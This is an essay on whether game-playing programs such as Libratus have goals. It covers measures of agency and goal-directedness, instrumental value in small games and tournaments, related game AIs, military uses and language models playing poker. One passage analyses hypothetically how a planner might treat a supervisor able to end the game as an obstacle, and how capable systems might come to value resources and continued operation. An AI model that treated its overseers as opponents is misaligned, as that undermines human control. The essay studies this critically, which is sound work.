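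This dispute matters less for the poker programs. Shah objects to inferring goals from behaviour, but nobody has to infer a utility function from how Libratus plays, because its designers wrote one into the software as the number of chips won or lost at each possible ending of a hand. Libratus compares all actions on that single scale, so circular preferences can't arise. It remains unclear which part of the system, if any, has these payoffs as a goal.

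### The solver, the strategy and the designers

At least three things could be said to have a goal: the *solver*, which computes a strategy; the *strategy* itself, which is a finished table; and the designers, who chose the game, the payoffs and the abstraction. These are easy to confuse. For instance, the solver compares outcomes and produces the strategy, but it doesn't follow that the strategy pursues outcomes.

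Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. The rock's effect is as reliable as the firm's, but it is not the reason the rock is that size.

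Kenton and colleagues' borderline cases apply quite directly to poker. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so it fails their test. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces.

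Suppose a casino changes the rules so that the worse hand wins. If we change the payoffs to match and run the solver again, it produces a strategy that protects its bad hands and bluffs with its good ones. The solver therefore passes this test of steering towards outcomes, but the old blueprint fails because it would go on raising with aces. The designers pass too, since Claudico's developers removed its largest bets in the middle of the match when those bets looked like mistakes.

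During play, Libratus falls between the solver and the blueprint. If a programmer changed the payoffs between hands, the search on the river would immediately start looking for strategies that suit the new rules. It would not adapt completely, because its estimates of what each opposing hand should earn would still come from the old blueprint. The program also wouldn't discover the new rule by itself, but that doesn't count against it, because the test concerns what a system would do once suitably informed. People also have to hear about a rule change before they can respond to it.

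Kenton and colleagues add a test for distinguishing what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. They cut the link between a variable and everything it affects, then change how the variable behaves and check whether the agent still adapts. We can apply this test to folding in Kuhn poker by having the rules treat every bet as called, even if the opponent says "fold". The solver's strategy would then be the same whether opponents said "fold" often or never. It would also stop bluffing, since betting the jack would always lose two chips, while checking it loses one. Getting the opponent to fold is therefore only a means to winning chips.

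Abram Demski makes a different distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try many candidates, score each one and keep only the final choice, like an algorithm searching for good neural network settings. A *control* process gets one path through the world and has to act well throughout, like a heat-seeking missile. Demski thinks game-playing AI is best viewed both ways. He classifies a chess program as a controller with a selection process inside, because it plays one real game but examines many possible moves before each turn.

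The distinction between selection and control also applies to poker programs. The blueprint's solver is mostly a selection process, since it runs through billions of simulated hands before any real play. It is unusual because each strategy's payoff depends on what the simulated opponent has learned so far, whereas Demski's typical selection process scores each candidate independently. The finished blueprint is a controller that does no search, while Libratus on the river is a controller that searches as it plays, like a chess program.

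Demski quotes a stricter definition from an essay on mesa-optimization, under which a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. By that definition, the solver is an optimizer, while the blueprint, like a bottle cap, is a product of optimization. Demski is wary of drawing the line there, pointing out that plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no visible search, and that a system could optimize powerfully for the wrong thing without planning to.

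A distillation of Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* places systems on a spectrum, from those that compute the best response on the spot to those that evaluate a fixed function. Libratus moves along this spectrum during a single hand.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from their own cases that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for the blueprint, which raises with aces because of comparisons the solver made months earlier. Failing the test doesn't make the blueprint harmless, since a fixed table can beat people too. The test is useful for predicting where adaptation will occur, and a blueprint won't work around an obstacle that its solver didn't account for.

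### A measure of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a utility function $U$ and a policy $\pi$ (their word for a strategy), they define

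$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, each with $|D|$ options, and $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that a model player gives to the option the system takes, given what it can observe. The model players cover all levels of skill at maximizing $U$, and each is as random as possible for its level. The score therefore measures how much better the best model player predicts the system than blind guessing does. With natural logarithms, a mouse choosing between two options scores 0.19 if it heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does.

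MacDermott and colleagues test the measure on small grid worlds, but Kuhn poker is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose Player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy that never bets first, so Player 2's only decision is whether to bet after a check. The best model player here is a perfect one. The table compares its betting rate with the equilibrium rate.

| Player 2's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Equilibrium bets | Model player bets |
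|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | 1/3 of the time | 1/2 of the time |
| Queen | −1/2 | 0 | Never | Never |
| King | 7/6 | 1 | Always | Always |

The queen and the king each contribute 0.69 and the jack contributes nothing, so the average is 0.46, two thirds of the maximum. A model player who wants only chips from this opponent has no preference between betting and checking the jack, so it does each with equal probability. On this measure, the bluff counts as noise. Player 2 bluffs at exactly one in three because a different Player 1 could exploit any other rate, and the goal of winning chips from this Player 1 doesn't explain that choice. The bluffing rate therefore reflects the worst-case objective, as the case for a difference in kind would predict.

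Rock-paper-scissors is a more extreme case. An equilibrium player chooses every option equally often, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that uniformly random behaviour scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any utility function, so a perfect player scores the same as somebody pressing buttons at random. This is a limit of judging by behaviour, and they warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. They add that examining a system's internal algorithm could have advantages over a behavioural measure like theirs. That is difficult for a neural network, but Brown and Sandholm's algorithm can be examined because they published it.

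They also prove that a system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any utility function its decisions cannot affect. In the research format, the rules reset the stacks after each hand, so Libratus cannot influence how many chips it starts the next hand with. It follows from the rules alone that its goal-directedness towards a larger starting stack is zero.

### Paying to see the coin

If the absence of wider aims comes from the game, changing the game should change the aims without any change to the solver. Matching pennies is a simple game that can show this. The opponent hides a coin, heads or tails up, and the player guesses which. A correct guess wins one chip from the opponent and a wrong guess loses one. At equilibrium, both sides choose heads half the time, and the average payoff is zero.

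Suppose the player can now pay the opponent $c$ chips to look at the coin before guessing. Looking and then guessing correctly earns $1-c$ every time. A player who doesn't look averages zero against an opponent who hides the coin at random. So the equilibrium player always looks if $c$ is below 1 and never looks if $c$ is above 1.

Counterfactual regret minimization reaches this result in a few steps. Here $c = 0.4$, and the algorithm updates both players after each iteration. By symmetry, the opponent never has a reason to favour heads or tails.

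| Iteration | Probability of looking | Value of looking | Value of guessing blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first iteration the simulated player pays to look but then guesses at random, so the fee is wasted. The regret for looking is negative, so the player stops looking. But regrets also build up at the decisions that follow a look, because the counterfactual values leave out the player's own probability of getting there. By the second iteration, the strategy would guess correctly after looking. This makes looking worth the fee, and by the fourth iteration the player always looks.

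The only additions to the game are one more action and its price. The payoffs for right and wrong guesses and the update rule stay the same, and the program gets no payoff for knowing anything. Information becomes worth acquiring because it helps to win chips, which is the pattern MIRI predicts for money, influence and computing power. Someone watching only the finished strategy might say that the program wants to know where the coin is.

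The measure of goal-directedness changes just as abruptly, entirely because the game has changed. The original equilibrium strategy scores zero. In the new game, the player chooses among three options and then between two, always taking the single best one, so the strategy scores the maximum, $\log 3 + \log 2 \approx 1.79$.

The example also shows that no amount of computation will lead a solver to look at an opponent's cards if looking is not on its list of actions. Seeing those cards would have helped Libratus far more than any improvement to its bluffing. It made no attempt to see them because its model of poker contained only folds, calls and raises, so it could never evaluate a plan that involved a camera or a bribe.

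### Chips as a means

Matching pennies widens the range of actions, and a poker tournament lengthens the horizon, because players keep their chips from one hand to the next and are eliminated when they run out. Chips have no cash value. Prizes depend on the order in which players finish, so chips are valuable only to the extent that they help a player finish higher.

*ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies a small version of a poker tournament, with three players and 45 chips in total. The prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Players can only fold or go all-in, and there are 946 possible arrangements of the stacks. A table lists each player's expected prize money for each arrangement. The solver still computes only to the end of the current hand, but it now values the resulting stacks in dollars from the table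 instead of in chips.

The standard way to fill in such a table is the Independent Chip Model (ICM), which sets a player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips and assigns the lower places by the same rule. With 15 chips each, everybody's position is worth $333,333. Suppose one player goes all-in and another calls. The winner has 30 chips, which ICM values at

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 750{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 250{,}000 \approx 583{,}333$$

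dollars. The loser is out with nothing, and the third player, who did nothing, is now worth $416,667 instead of $333,333.

Doubling up gains $250,000 and going broke loses $333,333. An even gamble for the whole stack therefore loses about $41,667 on average, whereas in the research format it breaks even. Leaving aside the blinds, a player needs to win 57% of the time to break even here. A solver that uses these values will turn down gambles that it would accept in a single hand. No one gave it a payoff for survival, but it behaves as though it wanted to survive because a player has to stay in to win first prize.

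ICM ignores where players sit, although the seat determines who posts the next blinds. Li and Huang compute a more accurate table of values from the tournament itself. When each player has 15 chips, the dealer's position is worth $341,568 in their table and the big blind's is worth $322,973. ICM also leaves out the pressure that a player with a large stack can put on one with a small stack. The chip leader can go all-in against a player with fewer chips without risking elimination, but that player has to risk everything to call.

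The strategy computed from the more accurate of the two tables changed how often players went all-in by an average of 14% relative to the ICM strategy, and by 32% for the dealer. It earned $214 more in expected prize money per hand on average, with a median gain of $76. The gain averaged $434 in the quarter of positions where the stacks were most unequal, and $92 in the quarter where they were most even.

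Both strategies take later hands into account, since both treat chips as a means to prize money. They differ only in how well they estimate what chips are worth. The $214 figure favours one of them, because it comes from scoring both with the table that strategy was built to maximize. In one check, Li and Huang scored both with ICM values instead, and the ICM strategy came out ahead. The best evidence comes from tournaments they played out to a winner and scored without any table, where the gain rose to $938 per hand.

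The experiment shows that a solver can pursue a long-term aim while searching only a short way ahead. Both solvers plan for a single hand, as Libratus does. The long-term aim comes from the payoffs at the end of the hand, which summarize everything that could happen afterwards. So it matters less than it seems that Libratus looks no further than the current hand. It has no long-term aims because its payoffs are chips, which are reset for the next hand. If the payoffs were prize money instead, the same depth of search would produce play that protects a stack over many hands.

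To an observer, such a program might appear to value chips for their own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards that variable as towards the outcome. They call the intermediate variable a *pseudo-terminal goal*. In the tournament, the current hand affects the prizes only through the resulting stacks and seats, provided that opponents don't remember how anybody played. Judged by its play, the program would therefore score at least as high for goal-directedness towards chips as towards money.

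### What is left of the difference

The worst-case objective is the strongest argument for a difference in kind. A program that looks for a guarantee behaves differently from one that maximizes its winnings against a predicted opponent. It passes up profit against a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock, and in poker it bluffs at a rate not chosen to suit its current opponent. Anyone who assumes that a capable agent must be maximizing its results against its current opponents will misunderstand Libratus.

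But this difference concerns how a program treats opponents and doesn't limit what goals the program might develop. The guarantee covers every strategy the opposing side could use in the model. If the model included a supervisor who could end the game and reduce the program's payoff, the solver would treat that move like any other opposing move and look for a strategy that loses as little as possible to it. MIRI worries about systems for which people become obstacles, and a worst-case planner already assumes that the other side will be as obstructive as the rules allow.

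The fixed table is also a real difference, but only for part of the program. Playing from the table alone, without search, Libratus only roughly tied with an older program that the full agent beat. Brown and Sandholm added planning during play because it made the program stronger. At least in poker, then, competitive pressure favoured more outcome-steering during play, though the extra steering still aimed only at chips in the current hand.

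The poker programs lack open-ended goals because people limited the domain, time and amount of what the programs aim at, not because of anything special about equilibrium. The list of legal actions limits the domain, the payoff at the end of the hand limits the time, and the stacks limit the amount, since nobody can win more than 20,000 chips from one opponent in a hand. The coin example relaxed the limit on domain a little and the tournament relaxed the limit on time, and in both cases the same kind of calculation produced behaviour that looks like a new motive.

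These programs are therefore good evidence that a system can plan skilfully against determined opponents, bluffing included, without acquiring aims beyond its task. They are much weaker evidence about systems whose limits nobody specified. People who think that powerful AI will pursue wider goals can readily accept that a route planner doesn't. They argue that a route planner works entirely within the map it was given, while a generally capable system would have to build its own model of the world, and could learn from any sufficiently detailed model that resources and continued operation are useful. Libratus, like the route planner, worked within what it was given, and the rules of poker don't cover electricity, money outside the pot or the people who could switch it off.

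## What carried over from poker to other games and uses

A finished strategy, the algorithm that computed it, and the ideas behind the algorithm might each be useful outside poker. The finished strategy is the least portable. Libratus's blueprint gives probabilities for situations in heads-up hold'em, so it doesn't cover chess or a price negotiation. It doesn't even cover hold'em with different stack sizes. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* that earlier superhuman poker programs generally assume a certain number of chips or certain bet sizes. Recomputing a strategy for other amounts takes too long during play.

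The algorithms are easier to apply to other games. Anyone who supplies a game's rules, payoffs and a simulator can run counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on it, although the calculation may be far too slow if players can hide a lot from each other.

### Poker, dice, chess and Go

Brown and colleagues built ReBeL, a program that needs much less knowledge of poker than Libratus or Pluribus. It turns a game with hidden cards into one with no hidden cards. They illustrate this with a simple game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise.

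Suppose that each of two players holds one card, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call and raise with each of the 52 possible cards. The referee then picks an action at random, using the announced probabilities for the card the player holds. Both players heard the announcement, so they can update the probability of each card in the same way, and neither has private information. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. This game is strategically identical to the original one if the players know each other's strategies.

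ReBeL searches from such positions with CFR, and a neural network estimates the values where the search stops. Each search result becomes a training example for the network. The program then moves to one of the stopping points and searches again, repeating this until the hand ends. DeepStack also used networks to estimate values, but its developers trained them on randomly generated situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by putting stones on the board at random.

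In a game with nothing hidden, ReBeL works much like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. ReBeL provably approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game if its network is accurate enough, but the experiments covered only hold'em and Liar's Dice, in which players bid on everyone's dice but see only their own.

In hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands. The standard error was 69, so the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 300. ReBeL is the more general method, but it beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 mbb/game, compared with 63 for Libratus. In four small versions of Liar's Dice, the better version of ReBeL had an exploitability of at most 0.024. Ordinary CFR on the whole game was roughly ten times less exploitable, but it quickly becomes impractical as the game grows.

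ReBeL needed separate rules and a separately trained network for each game. In poker, it also relied on some human input, because the developers limited it to nine actions at a time, based on typical bet sizes.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) tested one method on four games. The program also combines CFR with a neural network, but it builds its search tree gradually, by repeatedly updating the regrets on the current tree and then adding positions where play seems likely to go. The table shows some of the results.

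| Game | Training steps | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3 million | Stockfish 8, four threads, one second of search | Higher rating |
| Go | 1 million | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | More than 1,100 rating points higher |
| Go | 1 million | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | Won 2 of 400 games |
| Hold'em | 1.1 million | Slumbot | Won by 7 ± 3 mbb/game |
| Scotland Yard | 17 million | PimBot, 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games |

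In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive around a map of London. They see which kind of transport he takes but learn his location only in certain rounds. The hidden information therefore depends on his choices, whereas in poker it depends on the deal.

Student of Games is good evidence that CFR can be the basis of strong play in very different games. It also shows the drawbacks of generality. In chess and Go it was weaker than AlphaZero, and Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when no information is hidden. In poker it relied on people to cut about 20,000 possible actions down to four or five. Schmid and colleagues also trained it separately for each game, so what it learned in chess did not improve its poker.

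### Stratego

ReBeL and Student of Games both have to consider every private hand a player could hold, and hold'em has 1,326. Stratego is a board game in which each player tries to capture the other's flag. Before the first move, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the most successful Stratego program, said that the techniques developed for games like poker could not scale to Stratego, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

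DeepMind's answer was to do without search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepNash, a neural network trained by self-play. Ordinary self-play can cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash prevents this by giving each player a reference strategy and changing the payoffs to

$$r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{ref}}(a_{-i})}.$$

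Here $r_i$ is the ordinary payoff, $\pi_i(a_i)$ is the probability the player gave to the chosen action, $-i$ is the opponent and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If a player favours an action more than their reference does, their payoff for choosing it falls and the opponent's rises by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. With these payoffs, learning converges to one pair of strategies. That pair becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

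In matching pennies, Perolat and colleagues began with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads for both players. The first round settled at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Further rounds approached the equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third on its leaderboards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this record overstates its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program. They developed a rival system, so they had a reason to be critical, but a later result supports their argument. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

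Their own program, Ataraxos, brings search back without listing every arrangement. It uses one network to set up the pieces and another to move them, both trained by self-play. A third network, the *belief network*, learns from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a sample of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
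2. For each move it is considering, it plays on from those arrangements for up to 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
4. It shifts probability towards the better moves, with a penalty for straying too far from the move network's strategy, and picks a move at random from the result.

The table shows how much each part of the search matters, on a rating scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

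| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Search that treats the opponent's past moves as random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Search helped, as it had in Libratus, but without the penalty it did much worse than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty fitted its play too closely to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

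In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. As in the Libratus match, the human could study the program between games, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate the cost of DeepNash at $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on what one of its developers remembered.

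Ataraxos's developers used the same design for three more games. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against top players, playing three of the series without search. It also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. An equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee good results in either card game, so the evidence that the design works in them comes entirely from game results.

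Each game required new training and networks. For Stratego, the team also had to write a simulator that could process millions of moves per second and enforce the rules against endlessly chasing a piece. Sokota and colleagues say their approach makes practical AI possible for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed." Such simulators are much harder to build for a business or a war than for a board game.

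Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) also relied on a fast simulator in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The network trained by self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with rewards only for winning, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, but like DeepNash and Ataraxos, their new program learned without CFR. These programs resemble Libratus mainly in learning a hard-to-exploit strategy through self-play.

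### Announced and demonstrated uses

Brown and Sandholm suggested negotiation, pricing, cybersecurity and military planning as uses for the methods in Libratus. Brown and colleagues added auctions and self-driving vehicle navigation as possible future uses.

Sandholm founded two companies to pursue such uses. Strategic Machine covers poker, other gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot covers defence and intelligence. According to Carnegie Mellon University, both hold exclusive licences to technology from his laboratory.

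Strategy Robot received the best-known contract, a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in late August 2018, according to a *Wired* article reproduced by CNAS (2019). The contract is often dated to 2019, when the article appeared. It supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that tries to speed up the military's use of new technology. Sandholm would not discuss specific projects, but said the company's technology could handle simulations of decisions such as where to place military units, according to the longer extract in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*.

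HigherGov, a contract database, lists a later Air Force research contract with Strategy Robot that ran from December 2020 to August 2022 and paid $2.7 million. In the project summary, the company says it had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018. This confirms that the military paid for planning research, but not that commanders relied on the results. The Army also funded Sandholm's university research, with grants of more than $100,000 a year for three years, according to Quartz. Quartz also describes his proposal to use game theory to steer the evolution of organisms, for example to defeat disease.

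An undated US research topic listed by G2Xchange is a request for software that computes approximate Nash equilibria for military operations involving thousands of ships, aircraft and other assets. The software should learn by self-play in a simulator, without assumptions about the enemy's tactics, and defeat experienced human teams. It should also run on modest computers and produce plans that commanders can understand. Much of this resembles Libratus or Pluribus applied to war, but the request doesn't show that anybody has built such a system.

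Even a successful system would find an equilibrium only of the simulated war, and people would have to decide what each side can do in it and what each outcome is worth. A real enemy could do something the simulator left out, just as a poker player can make a bet the abstraction left out, but war has no rulebook that lists the remaining moves. Farina is cautious about practical use for a different reason. He says in RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* that people must have the final say over a program's recommendations, so they first need to be able to judge what those are based on. He adds that there is still a long way to go.

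### Withheld code and study tools

The most immediate practical use of a poker program is to play poker for money, which would often be cheating. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Pluribus but withheld the program because people play poker commercially. The concern was greater with ReBeL, which can compute a strategy for any stacks and bet sizes within seconds. Partly for this reason, Brown and colleagues withheld its poker code and released the Liar's Dice version instead. The Ataraxos code for Stratego, Hanabi and *dou dizhu* is public.

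Poker players can study equilibrium strategies with commercial software, even though these programs were withheld. IBTimes UK's *How AI Tools Are Quietly Changing Online Poker Strategy* describes PioSolver, which calculates equilibrium play for situations the user sets up, and PokerSnowie, which reviews a player's past hands for mistakes. The article credits Libratus with starting this change in strategy but gives no evidence for that, and its claim that AI learned from millions of recorded hands is wrong for Libratus and Pluribus.

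Nobody can memorize a full strategy, so people who study with a solver have to look for patterns that apply to other hands. For example, larger bets can include a larger share of bluffs. A person can apply this principle to a bet size they have never studied, so it transfers better than a blueprint does.

### From poker search to reasoning models

Noam Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, which Sequoia Capital describes as the company's first major attempt at general *inference-time compute*. This means spending more computation on answering a question rather than on training a larger model beforehand. Brown's (2026) Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, present poker as an early example of why inference-time compute helps.

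He recalls that the Annual Computer Poker Competition became a contest to scale up models. According to a comment on caihuaiguang's website, apparently by Brown, Pluribus didn't qualify for the competition because it did so much planning during each hand. Developers of competition programs therefore had good reason to use their computation to prepare larger strategies.

The slides cite the tests of safe subgame solving as evidence for the value of planning. In the larger two-round game, adding subgame solving during play to the coarsest blueprint reduced exploitability nearly as much as making the blueprint's hand groups 150 times finer.

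Brown then asks whether language models have a general way to use extra computation like this. One simple method is to generate many answers and choose the most common. This raised the score of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test, but the improvement levelled off before 100 answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains reasoning models such as o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering. Brown says o1 ran for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems built around such models now run for days or weeks.

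In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on Brown's talk, Liu makes the comparison explicit, writing that planning at decision time had already produced large gains in poker and Go. The hosts of a podcast with Brown write in their notes, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that one unit of computation at test time is worth 1,000 to 10,000 units of model size. This ratio is their summary, not a measurement, and it surely depends on the task. They also say that reasoning models became possible only after GPT-4. In poker, by contrast, search greatly improved even very coarse blueprints.

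The comparison is useful, but only the general idea carried over. A poker search has a complete list of legal actions and an exact payoff at the end of each hand. A language model working on a proof has neither, and it doesn't compute regrets or an equilibrium. The idea also had precedents outside poker. Brown's slides include Go, and researchers had already found that prompting language models to reason step by step improves their answers.

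Brown also says that safety tests of whether a model could help with catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack, typically spend less than $100 on running the model, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Such tests could therefore miss abilities that appear only with more computation. Testing only Libratus's blueprint would likewise have missed much of the full program's strength.

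## Language models at the poker table

Language models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude can play poker, although they were not built for it. They learned from large collections of text that include poker strategy books, forum discussions and expert commentary, and the same model can also write software or translate a letter. Libratus, by contrast, was built to play only one game. By 2026 the best language models played passable poker but still lost to a specialized program.

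### Results against a near-equilibrium program

GTO Wizard, which makes poker study software, tests language models against its program GTO Wizard AI. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium play. The program computes a near-equilibrium strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands, where 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/game.

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for 13 language models in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Each played 5,000 hands, and GPT-5.3 played a second set with less reasoning. At every decision, the model read a description of the hand so far, explained its reasoning and named an action. It had no calculator or other tools. The table shows some of the results, corrected for luck with AIVAT. The ± figures are standard deviations of the match result.

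| Player | Result (bb/100) | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16 ± 3 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $72 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60 ± 15.1 | $612 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 | – |
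| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $403 |
| A program that acts at random | −284.9 ± 30 | – |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a program that folds every hand unless it can check for free. Those free checks are why the program loses slightly less than the theoretical 75 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) for always folding. In under three years, OpenAI's models improved from GPT-4's result to a loss of 16 bb/100.

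Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.3 only slightly, if at all. The extra-high setting cost more than three times as much and took over five minutes per hand on average, but the improvement of 2.2 bb/100 is smaller than the uncertainty in either result. By contrast, search during play turned Libratus's rough tie with Baby Tartanian8 into a clear win.

Provost and colleagues think the models are approaching the level of human professionals, but no people took part in the test. The closest comparison is probably the Libratus match, in which four specialists lost 14.7 bb/100. They faced a different program and spent part of the match on risky experiments, so the similarity to −16 doesn't mean much. Still, it suggests that the best models no longer lose at an absurdly high rate.

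The score also leaves out frequency mistakes, such as bluffing too rarely. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent, so it profits only from expected-value mistakes, which lose money against perfect play. A professional who studied GPT-5.3 for a few days might therefore win far more than 16 bb/100 from it.

### Playing one hand instead of a range

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misreads about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for suited cards or the reverse. Most of these errors happen before the flop and then affect the rest of the hand. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a four and a seven with two more fours among the shared cards, which gave it three of a kind, but it wrote that it had a king and a queen, "complete air with no pair." Libratus can't make this error because its software tracks the cards exactly.

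The models also randomize too little. When GPT-5.3 is in the big blind and the opponent raises, it reraises only with its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who notices this can fold most hands to a reraise and lose very little. GPT-5.3 has the same problem as a Kuhn poker player who bets every king and never bluffs with a jack.

Provost and colleagues trace this to how the models reason. The models seem to look for the action with the highest expected value for the cards they hold, without accounting for the other hands they could have held. But the right bluffing rate depends on the whole range of possible hands.

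The models may have picked up this habit from their training text. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that people who write about poker usually argue for a single best action, and rarely for betting a hand 30% of the time. These writers also often pick hands where somebody exploited a weak opponent. In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an open model on posts from a poker forum. It learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but did not reliably learn how to balance a range.

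A less pessimistic view is that the models can work out an equilibrium when the problem is small enough. *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, an informal blog post by weyxie, describes tests of three Claude models on simplified last-round poker games. All three did badly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came close to equilibrium from first principles and could also find good replies to a fixed opposing strategy. The post gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the stronger models can find equilibria and that full hold'em is too large for them.

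### Language models against each other

Google DeepMind, Kaggle and Google Cloud developed a platform on which language models play games against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, lying and voting. In poker, each pair of ten models available in February 2026 played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, 900,000 in total, with stacks reset to 100 big blinds after each hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played each sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

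| Model | Result (bb/100) | Folds to an opening raise | Reraises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 23% | 31% |
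| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 21% | 18% |

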